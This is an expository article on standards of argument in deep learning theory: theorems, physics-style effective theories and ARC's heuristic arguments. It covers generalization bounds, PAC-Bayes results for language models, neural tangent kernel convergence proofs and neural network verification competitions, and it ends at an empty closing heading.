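# Proof, effective theory and heuristic argument in the theory of deep learning

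## Three standards of argument about a trained network

The theory of deep learning is the attempt to explain mathematically how artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, come to behave as they do. The field has no agreed standard of argument. Some researchers prove theorems about networks. Others use methods from physics to derive approximate formulas, which they check by experiment. A smaller group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, wants to turn mathematicians' educated guesswork into a formal method with its own rules.

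### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The simplest type, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and repeats. With two intermediate layers this gives

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the matrices and φ is the nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of an intermediate list is a neuron. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. An MLP of width 256 with four intermediate layers, and with inputs and outputs of the same size, has five matrices and 327,680 weights. The largest current systems have hundreds of billions.

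Nobody sets these weights by hand. Developers draw the starting values at random (random initialization) and choose a training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples fall from the wanted ones. They then lower the loss by gradient descent, which repeats the step

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

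Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, intermediate signal and loss value in this process. In their account, the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Someone who has all the weights can compute the network's output on any given input but may still have no idea how it behaves across untried inputs.

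Theorists can reduce the complexity by studying the infinite-width limit, the simpler mathematical object that a network approaches as its layers grow ever wider. Each neuron then adds up so many small contributions that their individual details stop mattering, and the network's random outputs follow a bell curve that a theorist can calculate.

### Theorem, effective theory and heuristic argument

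A theorem follows with certainty from its stated assumptions, but it gives no information where they fail, even if they nearly hold. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) studied how to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and take the mean. They proved that a procedure that calculates from the weights, without running any inputs, can reach the same accuracy while reducing computation by a factor of the width. The proof assumes random, untrained weights, a fixed depth, a sufficiently large width, a sufficiently strict accuracy target and a polynomial nonlinearity. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the ReLU networks in their main experiments, and the evidence for those networks is only empirical. They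 expect the proof to extend to ReLU with more work.

An effective theory describes a large system approximately, using a few aggregate quantities, and its users judge it by how well it predicts measurements. The standard example is the physics of gases. Engineers had laws for the behaviour of steam well before physicists explained those laws by the statistics of molecules. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, recall this history and propose to treat neurons much as physicists treat molecules. They also hold that predictive accuracy must come before mathematical convenience. The strict infinite-width limit, their starting point, is easy to solve, but the version they study omits the way signals inside real networks adapt to the training data. They therefore add a correction inversely proportional to the width. Simon and colleagues favour the same style of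 theory and want its limits stated explicitly. They expect their own theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere.

A heuristic argument derives a best estimate rather than a certainty, and further arguments can overturn it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains the idea by comparison with a proof-checking program, which returns no verdict when given a text that neither proves nor disproves a statement. Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would always return a number. It would start from a default estimate and revise it as people supply arguments. It could give an estimate at every stage by using the presumption of independence, which means multiplying the probabilities of two events when one knows of no connection between them. All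 the other steps in their examples are ordinary deduction. They leave finding exact rules for the presumption as an open problem.

Effective theories and heuristic arguments both give approximate answers without a proof, but the reasons for trusting them differ. Researchers test an effective theory by experiment and reject it if a prediction fails. They can reject a heuristic argument without any experiment if someone points out a connection it left out.

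### Certainty, averages and evidence

A conclusion about a trained network can be certain, cover the worst case, or be derived from the network's internals. These are separate properties, though "rigorous" is easily taken to mean all three.

A theorem can be certain and still leave individual results uncertain. The theorem of Wu and colleagues is certain, given its assumptions, but it concerns the average error over random networks, and the procedure may do worse than that on a particular network. The basic statistics of sampling are also theorems. If a tester averages the results of N independent runs, the expected squared error is exactly the variance of a single run divided by N, but any particular average the tester obtains is still uncertain.

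A worst-case bound holds for every case that the assumptions allow, while an average-case prediction describes what happens typically. Wu and colleagues observe that most of the literature on wide random networks fixes an input and averages over the random weights, which describes a population of networks. They instead fix the weights and average over inputs, which describes one network. This difference matters a good deal for a safety claim, because a company deploys a particular network and the population average may not fit it. Even a network that does well on average over inputs may fail every time on a particular input. Simon and colleagues say that the theory they see emerging prioritizes accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That choice seems sensible for forecasting a training run, but less obviously so when an attacker might choose the input.

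Finally, a claim about a network's behaviour may come from its weights or from its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a function that takes a string of n binary digits. A crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A person who reasons by sampling treats these inputs as representative and concludes that the average is about 1. A purely deductive estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is less than 10⁻²⁸ when n = 100, because it has established the output only on those inputs and has found no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others.

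Most people would trust the sampling estimate here, and they would be right if the function does return 1 everywhere. ARC replies that a function with such regular output should have a short explanation, and that the deductive estimator may return 1 once given that explanation. Unlike sampling, which needs only instances of the behaviour, an estimate from the weights needs a reason for it.

Measurement can also establish a network's worst case with certainty if every possible input can be tested. A network that accepts ten binary digits has 1,024 possible inputs, and an experimenter can run all of them. Effective theories do not fit neatly on either side of the division between weights and outputs. Roberts and Yaida calculate from the probability distribution of the starting weights, the training data and the learning algorithm, rather than from the weights of any one trained network.

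### A failure that needs three conditions

A second example, adapted from the same ARC essay, is simple enough to work through under each standard. Suppose a program classifies a network's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions, A, B and C, all hold. Each condition holds with probability 10⁻⁶ over the inputs the network will receive. The problem is to find the probability that all three hold on the same input.

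Someone who insists on proof, and who knows nothing about how the conditions depend on each other, can get this far:

0 ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

The upper limit holds because the three conditions cannot occur together more often than any one of them occurs. No proof from the same facts can narrow the range, because those facts allow both extremes. The probability is 10⁻⁶ if exactly the same inputs trigger A, B and C, and 0 if no input triggers more than one of them. Narrowing the range requires proving how the conditions are related in this network.

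Under the presumption of independence the answer is a single number:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

This figure is a trillion times smaller than the proof's upper bound. Christiano and colleagues note that such a figure expresses chance, as the odds on a roulette wheel do, and leaves out the possibility that the argument itself needs revising. For instance, a hidden common cause of the three conditions could raise the true rate by many orders of magnitude. In ARC's account this problem does not arise, because somebody understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent. But the presumption of independence requires only that nobody has yet found a connection.

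A physicist would probably ask what makes the conditions hold. If each one amounts to an internal signal crossing a high threshold, an effective theory might describe the three signals by their spreads and correlations, and give the failure rate as a function of the threshold. A rate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low to test directly, but one can lower the thresholds until each condition holds once in a hundred runs. If the signals are independent, all three conditions will then hold together about once in a million runs. A hundred million runs would show around a hundred such coincidences, enough to check the formula to within roughly 10%. If the formula passes with the correlations set to zero, it also gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the original thresholds. However, this extrapolates far beyond the tested range, and a correlation too weak to notice at the low thresholds has a larger effect at the high ones.

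The remaining option is to run the network and count failures. At a true rate of 10⁻¹⁸, a tester needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see one failure, which would take about 32,000 years at a million runs per second. After a million runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is a weaker limit than the proof gave without any test runs.

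The count is even less useful as an estimate of the rate. If the true probability is p, an estimate from a count over N runs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, whereas always answering "zero" has a squared error of p². The count therefore does worse when p is below about 1/N. Wu and colleagues make this point about sampling in general. When p is far below 1/N, almost every batch of N runs shows no failure, and the rare batch with one failure gives an estimate of 1/N, which is far too high.

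A tester who knows the structure and can watch the three conditions separately needs about a million runs for each, or three million in all, and can then multiply the three measured rates. A million runs will show a condition once on average, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude. It also depends on both measurement and argument, because multiplying the measured rates relies on an argument about the network.

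### Usefulness and confidence

The gap between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸ is large enough to determine whether anyone should deploy the network. If people use it a billion times a day, the proven bound allows up to a thousand catastrophes a day, while the heuristic estimate corresponds to one in about 2.7 million years. Only the proven bound is certain to be correct, but it is too loose to be of much use to a developer.

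One question for the theory of deep learning as a whole is which standard of argument gives predictions that people can use. Roberts and Yaida complained in 2021 of a serious disconnect between theory and practice, in which theorists made assumptions so unrealistic that their conclusions had no bearing on real networks. Five years later, Simon and colleagues write in an otherwise optimistic paper that theory still plays little role in the daily work of deep learning, though they list some exceptions.

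The other question is how confident each standard can make us that an AI system is safe. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the hope of using mathematical explanations, rather than ones in ordinary language, to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC also plans to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, a quantity like the failure rate in the example.

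The best standard of argument for choosing a learning rate may not be the best for assessing the risk of a catastrophe. An engineer who picks a learning rate from a faulty formula will usually find out during training and can try another value. If no practical test would reveal a catastrophe, the engineer has only the argument to rely on.

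## The case for theorems about learning

The argument for proof in deep learning is largely the one mathematicians made in the early 1990s. They were debating rigour among themselves at the time, as theoretical physicists had begun to supply geometry and topology with striking results that nobody had proved.

### Proof as a way of finding errors

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), compared proof in mathematics to experiment in the natural sciences, since both test speculation. Trying to prove a claim exposes mistakes and often turns up unexpected facts. Jaffe and Quinn objected to people presenting speculation as finished work, but they did not want to suppress it.

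Jaffe and Quinn's main argument was that proof gives mathematicians a literature they can rely on. Papers in the core mathematics journals are nearly always sound, so a mathematician can build on an old result without redoing it. Even a small proportion of serious errors would make that impossible. They gave several cautionary examples. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result on phase transitions in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues resumed their own work on the problem and eventually proved the result twice. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted the announcement. Jaffe and Quinn proposed "truth in advertising" as a remedy, meaning that authors should label conjectures as conjectures and leave much of the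 credit to whoever proves them.

They had also listed a theorem by the topologist William Thurston among the claims whose full proof never appeared. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians should measure progress by how well people understand mathematics rather than by the number of theorems. In his experience, people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak, and he thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people can sense these weaknesses. He also knew that proved theorems do not always accumulate. Early in his career he proved so many results about foliations, in papers so hard to read, that other mathematicians left the subject while many of its questions were still open. He still did not favour a lower standard of proof, and wanted proofs clear enough that any weakness would be easy to find.

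Thurston's example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had come to believe on the strength of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The experts were right about the theorem, but the proof had a gap that only became clear from the written details. Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it the following year.

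Theorems are attractive in deep learning because their assumptions are explicit. If a real network does not behave as a theorem predicts, at least one assumption must be false for that network, and researchers can look for it. Thurston's criterion is harder to meet, since a theorem about networks can be true without helping anyone understand them. Jaffe and Quinn themselves acknowledged that a way of working that harms mathematics may suit physics well.

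### From one network to all of them

Many of the theorems about learning concern generalization, which is how well a network trained on some examples performs on new ones from the same source. For a classifier, the training error is the fraction of the m training examples it gets wrong, and the test error is its probability of getting a new example wrong.

Suppose somebody fixes the network before drawing the examples. The training error is then an ordinary average of independent trials, and a standard inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

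test error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence the added term is half a percentage point.

This reasoning fails for a trained network, because gradient descent chose the network for its performance on those same examples. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error simultaneously for every network that training could have produced. If there are K candidates, each is allowed δ/K of the permitted failure probability, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ). An MLP with 327,680 weights, stored at 32 bits each, can take 2 to the power 10,485,760 different forms. With 60,000 examples, the added term comes to about 780 percentage points. The resulting bound is true but vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

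Counting networks is a crude measure because many of them compute nearly the same function. A finer measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best candidate network can match random ±1 labels on the given inputs, averaged over all such labelings. It is small if the candidates are too simple to fit noise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in effect measured this for real networks. They took CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained networks on the result as usual. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, and without the usual measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but 85.75%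 on the test images. A larger network fitted over 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

The Rademacher complexity of such networks is therefore close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound useless. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training algorithm also fails to explain the results, because these were identical in both runs. Such a bound has to allow for the roughly 90% error of the random-label run, so it cannot explain the 14% error of the other run. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks have no simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalize well on natural data.

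### An example where uniform convergence fails

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the weights that training finds. Many use the distance of the weights from their random starting values, in the hope that gradient descent stays within a small region. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained networks five layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. With m training examples, the test error fell as m to the power −0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m to the power 0.68, because the distance from the starting weights and similar quantities grew with the dataset. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

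They then proved that in some cases no choice of candidates can help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Each input has a short informative part equal to 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/m, and m is the number of training examples. The rest of the input is random noise in D dimensions, with an average squared length of 32 and D far larger than m. Starting from zero, one pass of gradient descent sets the weights on the informative part to 2mu and the weights on the noise part to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

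The classifier's score on an example, multiplied by the true label, is positive when the answer is right. On a new example, the informative part contributes 2mu · 2u = 4, and the noise contributes almost nothing, because a new random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the noise vectors in the training set. The classifier is therefore almost always right. On a training example, the noise vector is one of those in the training set, so it adds 32, for a score of about 36. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

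Random noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so the reversed dataset was as probable as the real one. Uniform convergence requires each candidate's error on every typical dataset to be close to its test error. Here the learned classifier has a test error near 0 but gets every point in the reversed dataset wrong. The best possible bound is therefore close to 100%, even if the candidates are limited to classifiers with tiny test error that gradient descent would produce. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in experiments on a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny, harmless fluctuations around the training data.

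The theorem applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) bounds the trained classifier's error through a surrogate, a related predictor that depends less on the training sample. The surrogates belong to a class where uniform convergence holds, which gives a bound on the original classifier in the same kind of example. The two papers do not contradict each other, because uniform convergence can still be one step in a proof about the trained classifier even though it fails when applied to that classifier directly.

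### Paying for information

A theorist can divide the failure probability unequally among the K candidates, giving each network h a share P(h), provided that the shares add up to at most 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data. The term ln K then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is small for networks with a large share. If networks with shorter descriptions get larger shares, the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, and is called a compression bound.

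PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. The prior P is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and the posterior Q is one chosen afterwards, usually a cloud of small random perturbations around the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much information separates the two, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

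test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2(m − 1) ).

Take m = 60,000, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(1,200,000) ≈ 14, and the added term is

√( 5,014 / 119,998 ) ≈ 0.204,

or about 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence costs almost nothing, and nearly the whole term comes from the divergence. To reduce it to 5 points, with the same number of examples, the divergence would have to fall to about 290 nats.

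A divergence of 5,000 nats is only about 900 bytes of information, for a network that may have hundreds of thousands of weights. The divergence can be this small if the training loss is flat around the solution, because the weights then don't need to be specified precisely and can vary a good deal without raising the loss much.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained MLPs on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and centered the prior on the random starting weights. They then ran gradient descent again, on the bound itself, to find a posterior that was as broad as possible while still classifying well. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats and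 the error bound was 16.1%, compared with a measured test error of 3.4%. They used a tighter form of the theorem than the square root above, which would have given a bound of about 24.5%.

Both figures describe the randomly perturbed network. The theorem does not cover the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) criticizes most later work for the same reason, since it applies to stochastic, compressed or quantized versions of a network (quantized means the weights are rounded to a few bits each) rather than the original.

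### Bounds for language models

Language models add two difficulties. The usual loss has no upper limit, because a model that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can give a very low probability to the token that actually comes next. Tokens are also not independent of each other. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi and colleagues, deals with the first problem by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. It deals with the second by treating whole documents or long chunks of text as the examples, which leaves far fewer of them. The bound is then non-vacuous only for a GPT-2 model restricted to a very compressible form. For long chunks, the best bound guarantees that the model picks the wrong next token at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing.

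Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treat each token, rather than each document, as a data point. They use theorems about martingales, which allow each token to depend on the text before it. Having many more data points lets them use much milder compression, and they report non-vacuous bounds for models as large as a quantized LLaMA2-70B. However, these bounds limit only the loss the model would have if the next token after each passage of the training text were drawn again, and they do not directly cover new documents.

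Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpen the token-level bound. They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best balance of size and data for a fixed amount of computation. If each weight takes 3 bits, the model stores about 0.1 nats of information per training token. The bound adds four terms to the training loss, and this figure, C, enters all of them except the cost of rounding. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens they come to roughly

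- C times the loss of random guessing: 1.2 nats per token
- the cost of mixing in uniform guesses: 0.47
- the cost of rounding the weights to 3 bits: 0.1
- a term for how much the loss varies from token to token: 0.03.

The total is about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2. In practice the gap between training and test loss is very small for models trained on only one or a few passes through their data, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack.

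Newer preprints replace the count of weights with a smaller quantity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a dictionary of features extracted from the model's activations. The table compares its bounds with the earlier ones.

| Source and system | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, digits in two classes | 16.1% error | 3.4% | 50% |
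| Finzi and colleagues, typical language model (rough estimate) | 3.8 nats per token | about 2 (training) | 10.8 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | 14.84 bits per token | 7.37 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | 13.60 bits per token | 6.43 | 17.97 |

The GPT-2 result depends on having enough data: with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

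Two preprints from October 2026 leave the weights out of the bound. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places its prior over data distributions. For an image network with 4.2 million weights, it reports an error bound of 8.78%, compared with a test error of 0.82% and a conventional bound of 946.8%. Training the network on random labels would be a good check on this result, since any valid bound has to become nearly vacuous when the network has only memorized its training data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bounds a network's error through the quality of its internal representation, but the bound is partly a test result because it requires the measured error on held-out examples.

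### Very wide networks

All these bounds take the trained network as given. Other theorems address whether gradient descent reaches a low training loss. This is not obvious, because the loss of a neural network can have many local minima.

The best-known proofs start from the errors on the n training examples, collected in a list r (output minus target). If the loss is half the sum of their squares and the learning rate is very small, the errors change at the rate

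dr/dt = −K r.

K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on i and j with respect to the weights. This entry measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also moves the output on the other. K generally changes during training. If it stays close to its starting value and its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, every component of r shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−λt), and the training loss goes to zero.

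Large width keeps K nearly constant. In a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, scaled in the usual way for these proofs, each neuron contributes about 1/√h of the output. The more neurons there are, the less each one has to move. Over the whole of training a neuron moves at most about n/(λ√h), and K remains safely positive if this distance is below about λ/n². Combining the two conditions gives

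h > n⁶/λ⁴,

up to constants. Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh proved a theorem with this requirement for ReLU networks in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018).

For 60,000 examples, n⁶ is about 5 × 10²⁸, and dividing by λ⁴ makes the required width larger still, because λ is below 1 in this setting. The networks of Dziugaite and Roy had between 300 and 1,200 neurons per layer, and the unusually wide network of Nagarajan and Kolter had 100,000. Later proofs need much less width. The proof in Nguyen (2021), *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Networks with Linear Widths*, requires only one wide layer, whose width can be proportional to n with a suitable initialization. That width is feasible for MNIST but not for language models, which train on trillions of tokens with layers thousands or tens of thousands of neurons wide.

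The proof probably has more serious problems than the width. If no neuron moves far, the network's internal representations barely change, and it behaves like a linear model on features fixed at random before training. This is called the lazy regime, and it leaves out the feature learning that many researchers consider the main strength of deep networks. Other ways of scaling a network with its width avoid this. Convergence also does not imply generalization. The proof never uses the labels' meaning, so it applies equally to random labels, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that a proof of convergence may therefore reveal nothing about generalization.

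The kernel still helps predict how quickly a network fits its labels. The part of the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks at a rate set by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so a network quickly learns labels that line up with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Random labels are spread over all the eigenvectors, including those with small eigenvalues, and should take longer to fit. Zhang and colleagues found that training slows as the share of random labels rises, though their networks were far narrower than the theorems require.

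### Whether loose theorems explain anything

A developer who only wants to know a network's test error has no use for most of these bounds. Dziugaite and Roy had 10,000 test images, and a simple theorem about averages shows with high confidence that the true error was at most half a percentage point above the measured error. Their PAC-Bayes bound was about 13 points above the measured error. Simon and colleagues add that classical learning theory worked best for simple models, and that neural networks train and generalize better than it can guarantee.

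Defenders of the bounds reply that the bounds are meant to identify which quantities control generalization. The divergence in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments supports this view. It was 5,144 nats for a network trained on true labels and 201,131 nats for one of nearly the same size trained on random labels, where the bound became vacuous, as it should. Among the networks trained on true labels, the one with the largest divergence had five times as many weights as the one with the smallest, but its divergence was only two thirds larger. The information that the weights hold about the data therefore seems a better guide to generalization than the number of weights.

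But a quantity can appear in a valid bound without mattering to generalization. Several bounds include the distance the weights travel during training, which grows with the dataset while the test error falls. Researchers therefore have to check by experiment, as a physicist would, that a quantity moves with the error. Finzi and colleagues show that the loss varies less from token to token as models grow, and they count this among the reasons larger models generalize better. By their own rough figures, however, the term for this variation contributes under 2% of their bound on the generalization gap, so most of any improvement would have to come from larger models needing fewer bits per weight.

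Theorems contribute most here when they rule something out. Experiments could only have shown that particular uniform convergence bounds fail. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, in their example, every such bound fails when applied directly to the trained classifier, including those nobody has thought of yet. Negrea and colleagues could then see which assumption to give up. Jaffe and Quinn had this kind of progress in mind, and Thurston would probably have approved too, because the example with the reversed noise makes it easy to understand why the bounds fail.

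For safety, these bounds have limitations more fundamental than being loose. They assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They also cover only the average error rate, so a bound of 8.8% allows a network to fail every time on some uncommon type of input. No proof from m examples alone can certify a failure rate much below 1/m. Proving anything stronger requires further assumptions about the inputs or an analysis of the particular network's weights.

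## Proofs about one particular network

Neural network verification means proving statements about the function a trained network computes, without considering how training produced the weights. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, and tries to show that f(x) lies outside S for every x in X. Often X contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs that give the wrong label. Such a proof is a worst-case bound over X, so it covers even the inputs in X that are rare or chosen by an attacker.

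### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose we want to verify that the output is never negative for any x from −2 to 2. This is true because the output is 0 when x is negative, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. We can see this by drawing the graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

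The simplest method, interval propagation, carries a range of values through each step. Since x lies in [−2, 2], h₁ lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the largest is 2 − 0, so y lies in [−1, 2]. This bound is correct but does not rule out a negative output. To reach −1, x would have to be at most 0 in the first neuron and equal to 2 in the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same x. Interval propagation includes such cases because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

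The loss compounds with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. For example, in a network without ReLUs, suppose one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back a and b. If a and b start in [−1, 1], the intervals after the two layers are [−2, 2], although the values themselves still lie in [−1, 1]. After twenty such layers the intervals are [−1,024, 1,024]. The loss also grows with width. In a layer of n neurons with random weights, the positive and negative terms in each sum mostly cancel, but interval propagation adds up their sizes, so the intervals outgrow the actual signals by a factor of order √n per layer, roughly tenfold at a width of 256.

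Linear relaxation reduces the loss by tying each neuron to the input with straight lines. Between −2 and 2, the graph of h₂ lies below the line that joins its endpoints, so h₂ ≤ (x + 2)/4. The graph of h₁ lies above the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≥ αx − (x + 2)/4.

With α = 1/4 the x terms cancel and y ≥ −1/2, which is better than −1 but still not enough. Other slopes give worse bounds here, and in a large network the verifier has to search for good ones. Some tools use zonotopes instead. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a center and a list of directions, where a point may move by any amount from −1 to 1 along each direction. Neurons that depend on the same input share directions, so their common movements cancel, and the layers of sums and differences above cause no loss.

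The verifier can finish the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x exactly, the line above h₂ becomes x/2, and y ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0. The property therefore holds in both cases. This method is called branch-and-bound search. The verifier computes a bound, splits any piece the bound doesn't settle, and repeats until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

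With enough time, such a search settles any question of this kind about a ReLU network, but there can be too many cases to check. If 300 neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but verification is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. For example, one can encode a logic puzzle in the weights of a small ReLU network so that the output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution, and verifying that network then requires finding out whether a solution exists.

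### What verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools. The networks included these:

| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | same class throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases |
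| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | rules about the turn advice over ranges of five flight variables |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image networks for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | same label under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label when chosen pixels change, from one to all 150,528 |

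The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, usually within a limit of seconds or minutes per question. By comparison, the first attempts on the collision-avoidance networks took up to several days per property and sometimes never finished. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Two researchers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

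The verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype with a late bug. They would eventually like each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the tool.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network for CIFAR10 labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the label is correct and stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for these networks, about 5% of the verification attempts exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds.

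VGG-16 has been a benchmark since 2022 and was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many weights, but the difference in what must be proved is probably more serious than the difference in size. A proof about VGG-16 concerns one photograph and images close to it, whereas a useful safety property of a language model would have to cover every text a user might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. The verifier would also need a mathematical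 definition of a harmful answer. The sentence classifier in the table avoids both problems only because a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers.

Some researchers certify pieces of a language model instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and bounds the attention in its first two layers for small regions around a handful of sample inputs. Attention sets how much each token draws on the others. The bounds partly describe how the model processes those inputs, but they don't yet establish anything about what it will write.

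### Proofs built on an explanation

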